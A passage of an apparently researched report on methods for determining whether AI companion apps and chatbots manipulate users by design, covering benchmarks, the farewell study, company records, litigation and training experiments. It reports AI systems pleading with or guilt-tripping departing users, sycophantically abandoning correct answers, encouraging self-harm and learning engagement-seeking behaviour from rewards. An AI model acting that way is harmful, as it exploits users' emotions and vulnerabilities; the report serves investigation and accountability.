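The researchers also collected only one reply to each prompt, with the model's temperature set to 0. At that setting a model almost always chooses the most likely next word, so the test could easily miss something the model does in one reply out of ten. The judging was uneven too. One judge agreed with people about sycophancy on 89% of replies, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27, because most replies contained no sycophancy and were easy to agree on.

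The paper's abstract says that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but its tests cannot establish this. GPT-4 showed bias towards its maker on 64% of the relevant prompts. But ChatGPT was the most famous chatbot, and a model could learn to praise it from ordinary text. Putting the same questions to rival companies' models would help, because if fame explains the praise, those models should praise ChatGPT too.

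Liu, Jing and colleagues, in *DarkBench+*, extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, ten categories and nearly 40 models. The average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English, though the rate for user retention was 72.4% and 75.2%. They too used single replies at temperature 0. They left refusals out of the count, which raises the rate for a model that often refuses.

The lower average does not mean that models had improved, because the prompts, categories and judges had changed. Llama 3 70B scored 61% on DarkBench, but 32% in Chinese and 30% in English on DarkBench+. Its score for anthropomorphism, or talking as if it were a person, fell from 60% to 5% in Chinese and 0% in English. Meta had released this model for anyone to download, so a silent update is unlikely to explain the drop. Scores like these can rank models tested the same way, but a court should not treat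 them as estimates of how often users are manipulated.

### Longer conversations

Newer tests let the conversation run over several replies. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the role of a companion in 1,300 situations. A second model played the user and pressed for a particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulation, control or encouraging self-harm. The models failed in 9.8% of conversations when the companion replied once and in 28.1% when it replied seven times. At seven replies, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.4% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.9%.

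This rise need not mean that models behave worse as a chat goes on, because a longer chat also gives them more chances to fail. In the seven-turn conversations, about 4.6% went wrong at the first reply. If every reply carried the same risk, the share with at least one failure would be 1 − 0.954⁷, or about 28%, almost exactly what Liao and colleagues found. Long chats are still worth testing, because 83.6% of the failures came after the first reply and a single-reply test would have missed them.

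ImpactBench is larger, with 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns and 809 measures of good and bad behaviour. The ten models tested avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the relevant conversations. Most human experts agreed with the model judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed (kappa = 0.667). Despite its name, the benchmark does not measure effects on people. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so its rates, like those of CompanionSafe, apply to models under pressure.

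### Effects on people

Researchers need human participants and a comparison group to find out whether manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, and it measures a model's manipulative cues separately from changes in what people believe or do. The comparison group read information cards instead of talking to a model.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for four weeks. Those whose assistant sought a relationship with them reported about 6 percentage points more sadness when conversations ended. Sadness also grew by about 2 points a week, averaged across all groups. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have attributed all of that growth to the relationship-seeking style.

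Users' complaints are a poor substitute for such studies. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with an assistant that used scripted dark patterns. Participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never did, so it is clear that few noticed the manipulation. Those who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations the assistant steered them towards. That figure overstates the effect of the steering, because some would have followed the same advice anyway.

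### The farewell study

De Freitas and colleagues measured how often companion apps manipulate departing users and whether the manipulation works. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app that pleads with users when they say goodbye reaches its most engaged users most often.

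Each of the audit's 200 conversations per app consisted of four exchanges and then a farewell picked at random from a list. The counts allow a 95% confidence interval for each app, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. For a share p of n replies, Wilson's formula gives

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Unlike the simpler textbook formula, it gives a sensible answer when the count is zero.

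| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | 52.1–65.6% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | 50.1–63.7% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | 25.0–37.7% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | 20.9–33.0% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9.4–18.9% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–1.9% |

PolyBuzz and Talkie are too close to rank against each other, but both are clearly above the other four. Flourish may still produce pleading replies to up to about one farewell in fifty.

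The paper's headline figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish, and including it gives 31.2%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for companion apps in general, because the study covered so few apps. If the five pleading apps were a random sample of all such apps, the interval for the average app would run from about 13% to 62%.

The intervals also don't cover mistakes in the method. Two of the researchers sorted the replies, and their team had predicted that Flourish would not be manipulative. The two agreed almost perfectly, but independent coders who did not know which app they were reading would have been better. About a third of the manipulative replies included a "premature exit" line such as "You're leaving already?", which some readers would call friendly. Without that category, roughly a quarter of the replies on the five apps would still count as manipulative.

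The researchers also reached Chai and Flourish through APIs, and these two had the lowest rates. That may be a coincidence, but apps and APIs can behave so differently that somebody should repeat the test in the apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so those rates partly reflect how the characters were written.

In the experiment with Jessie, the researchers' own chatbot, people stayed an average of 16 seconds after a neutral farewell, 42 after "I exist solely for you" and 98 after the hook about having one more thing to say. The paper claims that such tactics raise engagement "up to 14×", which amounts to three or four extra messages. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote more after a neutral farewell. The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye when the program told them to, so they may have been less eager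 to leave than real users.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 43 after the hook. The tactic that kept people longest did not make them say they were more likely to quit, so a regulator who waits for complaints or cancellations could easily miss it. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow users of the commercial apps over time, so the long-term effect on use is unknown.

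### Outward signs of design

Some patterns in an assistant's behaviour look planned, but each can also have an innocent explanation. Further tests can often show which explanation is more likely.

If an app sends many users the same sentence, somebody may have written it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user tries to delete a Character.AI account, a message warns of losing "the love that we shared". That text is part of the interface, so the company is responsible for its wording. In a chat, a model may repeat a stock phrase because it is the most likely reply. To test for this, an auditor can say goodbye in different words, switch languages and change the companion's personality. A generated message should change with the conversation, while a stored one will probably stay the same or appear in exact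 translation, so a line that stays fixed through all these changes is good evidence of instructed behaviour.

An auditor can also compare rival apps built on the same model. If one pleads when users say goodbye and the other does not, at least one company must have changed something. The first company may have added something that causes the pleading, or the rival may have noticed the pleading and filtered it out. To find out, the auditor can give the underlying model a plain instruction to be a friendly companion and say goodbye to it repeatedly. If the model pleads, the first company may only have failed to stop it. If it does not, the first company probably added something that causes the pleading, though perhaps only an instruction to be affectionate. The auditor must first confirm that both apps use the same version of the model, and companies often do not disclose which version they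 use.

If a companion app suddenly starts pleading with users who say goodbye, and no new model has been announced, this suggests that somebody edited the system prompt. The company may instead have updated the model without saying so, or put the auditor's account into an A/B test. An auditor who already runs the same conversations every day on several accounts can check whether unrelated behaviour, such as arithmetic or the length of answers, changed at the same time. If it did, a new model is the more likely cause. If only the goodbyes changed, and a dated version of the model on the API still behaves as before, the company has probably altered something in the app. It may have done so for a reason other than keeping users from leaving, such as making the companion warmer.

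De Freitas and colleagues emphasize timing as a sign, since the pleas arrive just as the user tries to leave. But a model can also learn such pleas from fiction, and some companions press users to stay throughout the chat. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions ended every turn with a follow-up question. The auditor should therefore compare replies to a goodbye with replies to a neutral message at the same point in the chat. If the companion is equally insistent after both, the timing is not evidence of design. If it is insistent only after the goodbye, imitation of fiction is still a possible cause.

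Timing around payment is more revealing. Suppose an auditor sends identical messages from accounts whose free trial ends tomorrow and from accounts with months left, and only the first group gets pleas. Nothing in the conversations can explain the difference. The company may use a different model for trial accounts, which the auditor can check by comparing the two groups on unrelated questions and by testing new trial accounts. If the model is the same and the pleas begin only as the trial runs out, the app is almost certainly giving the model information about the user's subscription.

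Someone at the company must have built that connection, but perhaps only to let the assistant answer billing questions. A model trained on renewals could learn by itself to exploit a trial's end date, much as Williams and colleagues' model exploited its notes about users. The pleas could therefore be either instructed or metric-driven, and the auditor would need the system prompt and training records to find out which.

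## What company records can show

Outside tests can narrow down the explanations for a chatbot's plea, but the company's own files hold the best evidence of what anyone asked for, measured or knew. Those files are enormous, and staff wrote most of them for reasons unrelated to explaining the assistant's behaviour. An investigator therefore does better to ask for particular records by name than for "all documents about manipulation", because employees may never have used that word.

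### The records to request

The table ranks records by how directly they bear on whether somebody asked for the behaviour. Launch decisions and complaints should rank higher if the question is whether a company kept a behaviour it already knew about.

| Record | What it can prove | Grade it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and their edit history | What the operator told the model, who changed it and when | Instructed; retained, if an edit reveals that staff had noticed the behaviour |
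| Guidelines for raters | What raters had to prefer or accept | Instructed, if they ask for the behaviour; metric-driven, if they ask for something that encourages it |
| Training examples | Whether the behaviour was in the sample answers, and who approved them | Instructed, if a person approved them |
| Definitions and weights of reward signals | What training made more likely | Metric-driven |
| A/B test plans and results | Which measure picked the winning version, and what staff saw | Metric-driven; retained |
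| Launch decisions | Who approved the release, and what they knew | Retained |
| Warnings from staff | When somebody inside predicted or noticed the behaviour | Retained; metric-driven, if the warning came first |
| User complaints | When the company had notice | Retained |
| Targets and bonuses tied to engagement | Motive | Metric-driven, if they shaped training or testing |

The investigator needs every version of the system prompt, with dates, authors and comments, because the current prompt may lack a line that staff deleted earlier. If an engineer removed "keep the user talking" with the comment "too clingy", someone had noticed the clinginess by that date. Many apps assemble the prompt for each conversation from a base text, a character description and notes about the user, so the investigator also needs the full text that the model received in the conversations at issue.

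Guidelines for raters are most useful when read alongside supervisors' answers to raters' questions. A guideline may ask only for warmth, which makes any resulting pleas metric-driven. But if a supervisor later told raters to prefer a sad goodbye because it is warmer, the company asked for that sadness.

An investigator can search the training examples, even if there are millions, for farewells and count the replies that plead with the user to stay. If hundreds of these pleas follow one template, someone probably included them on purpose, while a few among thousands of plain goodbyes probably got in by accident. The source of each example also matters, because a company that trains on users' conversations could pass an old model's pleas to a new one without anyone reading them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that Character.AI's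 own disclosure describes training on users' interactions.

The weights in a reward formula don't by themselves show how much each signal affects which answer wins, because that also depends on how much the signal varies between answers. Suppose a company scores each answer as 0.9 × helpfulness + 0.1 × predicted return visits. If competing answers to the same message typically differ by 0.1 points in helpfulness and by 2 points in predicted return visits, then helpfulness typically changes the total score by 0.09 and predicted return visits change it by 0.2. Predicted return visits then usually decide which answer wins, despite having one-ninth of the weight. The investigator should therefore ask for a sample of scored answers as well as the formula.

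Staff write an A/B test plan before they know the result, so it is good evidence of what they hoped for. Counting messages sent after a goodbye as success comes close to asking for an assistant that pleads with users to stay, whereas staff could count return visits for many harmless reasons. Records of the launch decision then show which results the approvers had and whose objections they overruled. OpenAI's release of its April 2025 GPT-4o update is the best-documented example of such a decision.

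The most important complaint records show who read each complaint, how that person classified it and whether anyone replied or changed anything. Warnings can also come from outside the company. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In their letter, as quoted by the Connecticut Attorney General, they object to companies using residents, "especially children, as guinea pigs". After receiving the letter, a company could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk, but the letter does not prove that the company's own assistant had the fault.

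No single record proves that the company did not foresee a behaviour. The company would need test reports showing that it had looked for such problems and found none, and complaint files and staff messages in which nobody had mentioned the behaviour.

### How investigators get them

In the United States, section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after launch. These questions cover much of the table. But the FTC generally has to keep trade secrets confidential and often publishes only combined findings, so an injured user may never see the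 companies' answers.

If the FTC suspects a violation, it can demand documents and sworn testimony from a particular company and ask a court to enforce the demand. The agency confirmed such demands in October 2026 and reportedly sought records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Neither report describes an inquiry specifically into flattery or pleading, but testimony would be valuable in one because a witness can explain what an abbreviation on a test dashboard meant or who had the authority to change a prompt.

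Most state attorneys general can issue similar demands before they sue. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a wrongful-death suit in 2024, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they identified "potential" violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. They tried to negotiate terms with the company but reached no agreement before it went bankrupt, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes attorneys general moving from inquiries to enforcement.

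Private plaintiffs rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. In federal court, a plaintiff can also make the company choose someone to testify on its behalf about a listed topic, such as how it defined its reward signals. This testimony is a good place to begin, because the plaintiff can then request records by the names the company uses.

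Lawsuits often settle during discovery, before the public learns anything. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) describes one example, Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. After most of the claims had gone on to discovery, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's side dismissed the case for good in October. The terms are not on the public docket. K.G.M.'s case against Meta and Google did go to trial, and the jury saw internal documents.

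European authorities have wider powers to obtain technical material. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can require documents and data relevant to whether a system complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to request information from the makers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can inspect the offices of the largest platforms and require explanations of their algorithms. A platform that gives incorrect or misleading answers can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover.

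Some developers now give outside evaluators access without being ordered to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

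Embedded assessors may see a reward signal or a staff warning before a decision is final, which a regulator arriving two years later cannot do. Their reports can also show what a company knew. If an assessor tells a company in May that its assistant makes users feel guilty for leaving, the company cannot claim in August that it did not know. But these arrangements are voluntary and concern safety in general, so if assessors report no manipulation, that may mean only that nobody was assigned to look for it. Neither company mainly sells companion apps, where guilt-inducing pleas to stay have been easiest to find.

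### Preservation, privilege and redaction

A company in an American federal case must keep relevant evidence from the time it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge can order measures to make up for the loss. If it meant to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. An ordinary order to save emails would miss much of the relevant evidence about an assistant, so the request should name the released versions of the model, the reward models, the prompt history, and the logs that link each conversation to a model, a prompt and an A/B test group. Without the old model, nobody can repeat a conversation from March under the same conditions.

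Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how investigators could lose such evidence. The company sought protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026, and Jones reports that it offered its models, training datasets and users' private conversations for sale or licence. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it had, in material respects, kept records of where each model's training data came from. With these records, an investigator could check whether the company trained later models on chats that users had complained about.

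According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), California's attorney general said the data for sale also include risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. A high score beside a chat full of emotional pressure would be evidence that the company's systems had recognized a vulnerable user, but not proof that an employee had looked at the score.

The attorneys general asked the court to reject the auction planned for 1 December, and had earlier asked it to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on them. They cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built from improperly collected data. Destruction would protect the children who wrote the messages, but it could remove the best evidence of how the chatbots came to behave as they did. A court could avoid this by having a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy until the lawsuits are over. Kentucky's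 suit, at least, can probably continue, because bankruptcy does not usually stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws. It does restrict how the state can collect money.

Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was legal advice. It does not cover the facts discussed in them, so a company may withhold its lawyer's opinion of a reward signal but not the signal's definition. Copying a lawyer into an email about users' return visits does not make the email privileged. American companies normally have to list what they withhold, and a judge can read disputed documents in private. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to protect communications with in-house lawyers in competition investigations (*Akzo Nobel*, 2010), and the Commission might take the same view when investigating an AI company.

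Redaction makes a public complaint harder for readers to judge, though not for the parties. The accusation often stays visible while the evidence is blacked out, and readers may assume that the hidden evidence is conclusive.

### xAI's prompt for Ani

Ani is an animated companion that xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025. Within days, users were circulating what they said was the character's system prompt. In that text, Ani is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend, in a codependent relationship, and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". In August 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok's own website was exposing the prompts behind several of its personas, including Ani. That is better evidence than a user's screenshot, since a model asked to reveal its prompt can make one up. But prompts change, and the website's text may have differed in places from the earlier one. xAI does not appear to have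 publicly disputed the circulated text or explained why it was written.

If the text is genuine, xAI instructed the model to act jealous and could not plausibly call the jealousy an accident of training. The circulated lines specify a character trait, and the model has to infer that a jealous girlfriend would plead when the user says goodbye. But a guilt trip is so predictable that the company could hardly call it unforeseen.

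The prompt is much weaker evidence of purpose. Its author may have wanted to keep people in the app, or to write an entertaining character for adults who had chosen one. An early draft, a comment on an edit, or a test comparing a jealous Ani with a relaxed one would help settle this, but none is public.

### Meta's content standards

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. It listed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child as acceptable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

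The document's origin is unusually certain because Meta confirmed that it was authentic. Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and asked Meta for the drafts and the names of the people responsible, which are the right things to request to find out whether the passages really were a mistake.

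The document permitted these replies but did not ask for them, so they do not count as instructed behaviour. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies. A rater who followed them would not have marked a romantic answer to a child as a violation, so training would have been less likely to discourage such answers, though it might not have encouraged them either. The standards are strong evidence that people at Meta had considered this behaviour and decided to tolerate it. If the chatbots were already flirting with children, that makes it retained behaviour. Meta's claim of error is hard to reconcile with the number of people who approved the text, though reviewers of a 200-page document may not all have read every example.

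### Kentucky v. Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas of the farewell study), on 8 January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed its characters "to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing" and that the defendants had full control over the model's training, including its reinforcement learning.

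Most of the evidence of intent that the public could read in January came from outside the company's files. For instance, the claim that the chatbots are "designed to create emotional bonds" is quoted from a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's use of media. Kentucky also quotes the founders' interviews. Shazeer compared the work to alchemy in January 2023, and that April he said the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks are good evidence of haste, but they do not show what the company rewarded in training, and having control over training does not prove how anyone used that control.

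Kentucky's argument about knowledge is stronger. Both founders had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google kept from the public because of safety concerns, and the state says they knew about those concerns when they left to build something similar. If so, they would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a lifelike chatbot to influence vulnerable people. The state goes further and infers actual knowledge of the dangers and "willful disregard" of foreseeable harm. A court would have to decide whether general concerns within Google about chatbots amount to knowledge of what Character.AI's chatbots would do.

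Many of the specific allegations were blacked out until 7 October 2026, when the attorney general filed an unredacted version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes chats from 2025 that the state cites. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged self-harm in a user who was considering it. Horwitz mentions no prompt, guideline or training example that asked for such replies, and says the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Users can write characters on the service, so it matters whether the company or a user wrote these, and whether the person chatting was trying to provoke them.

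These replies also fit poorly with the allegation that the company put engagement first. Cruelty is not an obvious way to bring users back, though it may hold some people's attention. The chats look more like a failure to filter dangerous output, which would support a negligence claim even if nobody had tried to make the chatbots more compelling.

An email sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025 may be the most useful evidence of the company's state of mind. In it, a user reported that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked their mental illness and urged them to jump off a bridge. If the email is authentic, the company had notice of at least one such reply from that day. Whether the behaviour then counts as retained depends on what the help centre did with the message and whether similar ones had already arrived. Bot Mutiny reports that company records cited by Kentucky showed more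 than 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18 by 13 March 2025. The company therefore had evidence that many of its users were young, and some other young users had presumably lied about their age.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted filing, though it has said that it prioritizes users' safety. In late 2025 it stopped open-ended chats for under-18s, which it described as "extraordinary steps" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, denies any role in developing its products. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). One reporter's attempt in October 2026, after the company had changed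 its safeguards, is weak evidence about 2025. No court has ruled on whether Kentucky's allegations are true.

### How documents mislead

An engagement target alone doesn't show that a company designed its assistant to manipulate users. A team told to raise return visits by 10% might fix crashes, improve the assistant's memory or let the assistant plead with users to stay, and only the last is manipulation. To connect the target with the pleading, an investigator has to find the steps between them, such as a reward signal based on return visits or an A/B test that the pleading version won. Bonuses strengthen the motive but don't show that these steps happened. Neither does praise of "stickiness" in a slide deck, which is common to nearly every consumer app company.

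One employee's message does not establish company policy. American courts will often admit it as evidence against the company if it concerned the employee's job, but its weight depends on who wrote it, who answered and what happened next. A junior engineer's joke about "making them beg" proves little if a manager replied that the line had to be removed, but a great deal if the manager replied by setting a launch date. Complaints tend to quote the joke without the reply, so investigators should always ask for the whole thread. The Amazon documents carried more weight than a stray remark because executives had repeatedly received reports of the same problem.

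Published statements of values are limited evidence because companies write them for outsiders. A company can sincerely promise never to exploit lonely users and still train its assistant on a score that rises when the assistant exploits them. The promise shows only what the company said it wanted, so an investigator has to compare it with the reward definitions and the answers that scored well to find out what training rewarded.

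Missing records are the hardest to interpret. A company with no memo about pleading may never have had the problem, or may not have noticed it. It may also have decided not to look, perhaps because a written finding would create a duty to act. Comparing what the company measured with what it ignored can help an investigator distinguish these cases. If analysts tracked return visits every hour and broke them down by age, but nobody read a sample of farewells, the company had the means to find out and used them on something else. A rejected proposal to test for emotional pressure would be stronger evidence that the company chose not to look, especially if it rejected the proposal because of legal risk and not cost. A small company that ran few tests of any kind is more likely to have been careless than to have deliberately avoided looking, though carelessness may still be enough for negligence.

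## What experiments on the model and its training can show

Company files can show what staff asked for, but not whether a particular instruction or reward produced the pleading. To find that out, an investigator has to change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. This requires access to the model, its system prompt, its reward models and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training.

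### Changing the system prompt

The easiest experiment is to run the same conversations with and without the system prompt, then remove its lines one by one. xAI's Grok team did this in July 2025 after Grok posted hate speech on X. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the team blamed three lines of the prompt, one of which told Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The statement came from the chatbot's own account, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes it to the people behind Grok. The team gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line mattered. Whoever wrote "keep it engaging" presumably did not want hate speech, so tracing a behaviour to a line of the prompt does not prove that the line's author wanted it.

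*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* compared two system prompts that gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. When the prompt also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues, compared with 8.8% when the prompt told it not to deceive anyone. Some manipulation can therefore appear when a prompt gives the model a goal without telling it to manipulate. However, the study had no test without a goal, so some of the 8.8% might have appeared anyway.

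The same instruction can also affect two models differently. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) told assistants to pursue aims such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, scores on ten-point scales rose by 0.70 for fostering dependency and 0.36 for emotional blackmail, and the simulated user resisted less. With GPT-5.4, the simulated user's resistance hardly changed. An operator who moves an old prompt to a new model therefore cannot assume it is still harmless. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested nine models under four system prompts and found that the prompt changed their scores but not the gap between the leading models and the rest. Some of the difference between two apps may therefore come from the models they use.

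An experiment can isolate the effect of a prompt only if nothing else changes. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two studies of a career-advice chatbot whose prompt was rewritten between them, but the participants also differed, so either change could explain the results. Companies often release a new prompt and a new model on the same day, which makes their before-and-after figures just as hard to interpret.

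### Comparing checkpoints

Running the same conversations on successive checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared, provided no important checkpoint is missing. Yang and colleagues found that SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 65.9% of the time after pretraining, 24.5% at a checkpoint between pretraining and fine-tuning on sample conversations, and 53.4% after that fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had therefore more than doubled the rate, though without the middle checkpoint it would have seemed to reduce it.

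A behavior may also come from an unexpected stage of training. In OLMo 3, preference training raised agreement with the user's opinions by only 2.2 percentage points, while the next stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, raised it by 11.7. An investigator who examined only preference training would have missed most of the increase.

Different tests can produce conflicting results for the same checkpoints. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. It abandoned the correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues measured a much smaller rise over the same stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used maths and medical questions and put the model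 under escalating pressure, so it was already giving in most of the time before preference training.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such conflicts are partly a measurement problem. How often a model changes its answer depends on how far the user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer at first, and later training mostly affects the firmness. It helps to compare answers given with and without pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does this across 741 checkpoints by having the user state an opinion, challenge the model or say something irrelevant. For a case about pleading, the investigator should build the test from farewells like those in the complaints, because a public sycophancy test may measure something else.

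### Testing the reward and retraining

To test a reward model, an investigator can write pairs of farewells of equal length and warmth, in which only one pleads with the user to stay. If the pleading versions tend to score higher, training on that reward probably encouraged pleading, provided the covariance condition described earlier holds. OpenAI ran a similar test to explain why its models mentioned goblins. It compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, and the reward for the "Nerdy" personality tended to be higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

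Finding no push toward sycophancy in training data is less informative than it seems. OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In many of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. Blank and colleagues used another model to detect agreement with the user, and found slightly less in the preferred answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Anyone who checked these pairs would have expected training on them to reduce sycophancy.

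Blank and colleagues found the cause by training new copies on the pairs of answers, with the large model's answers preferred over the small model's. These copies were sycophantic 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and the copies had apparently learned this difference from answers that did not show it. Across 15 other pairings, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained copies' sycophancy.

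A developer who chose those two models in 2025 had not asked for sycophancy and would have seen no sign of it in the examples. This comes close to unforeseen behaviour. But the developer could still have found the rise from 12% to 32% by testing the finished model. If they had released it after seeing that result, the sycophancy would have been retained behaviour.

An investigator who suspects a reward for return visits can retrain a small copy of the model without that reward, keeping everything else the same. If pleading disappears, the reward was probably necessary for it in the small copy. The result may not hold for a much larger commercial model. The same limit applies to the findings of Blank and colleagues, who trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Several training runs are better than one because chance alone can make two copies behave differently.

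### Dividing the blame between two causes

In an invented example, a companion app pleads with users to stay at 40% of farewells. Without its system prompt, the same model pleads at 12%. The checkpoint from just before preference training, also without the prompt, pleads at 3%. When the prompt is removed first and preference training second, the prompt accounts for 28 percentage points, preference training for 9, and earlier training for the remaining 3. If the app's operator wrote the prompt and another company trained the model, the operator seems mostly responsible.

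That conclusion may be wrong, because nobody has tested the earlier checkpoint with the system prompt. The table shows how two possible results would change the attribution. The figures in its lower rows are percentage points.

| | Earlier checkpoint with prompt pleads at 6% | Earlier checkpoint with prompt pleads at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of prompt before preference training | 3 | 32 |
| Effect of prompt after preference training | 28 | 28 |
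| Effect of preference training without prompt | 9 | 9 |
| Effect of preference training with prompt | 34 | 5 |
| Average effect of prompt | 15.5 | 30 |
| Average effect of preference training | 21.5 | 7 |

If the missing result is 6%, neither cause alone produces much pleading. Adding their separate effects to the original 3% gives only 15%, and the other 25 points appear only when the prompt and the preference training are combined. Removing either would prevent most of the pleading, so a court could reasonably treat both as substantial factors. If the missing result is 35%, the prompt produces nearly as much pleading without preference training as with it, and the company that did the training has a much better defence.

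The investigator also needs enough conversations. With 200 farewells for each combination, the 25-point interaction has a margin of error of about ±9 points. In the 35% case, the interaction is −4 points with a margin of about ±11, so the true interaction could easily be zero.

Experts can also describe the same results differently. One might say the prompt had the larger effect because it raised the rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 9 for preference training. Another might say preference training had the larger effect because it quadrupled the rate, from 3% to 12%, while the prompt multiplied it by 3.3. A report that gives all four rates lets a judge see that both experts are describing the same results.

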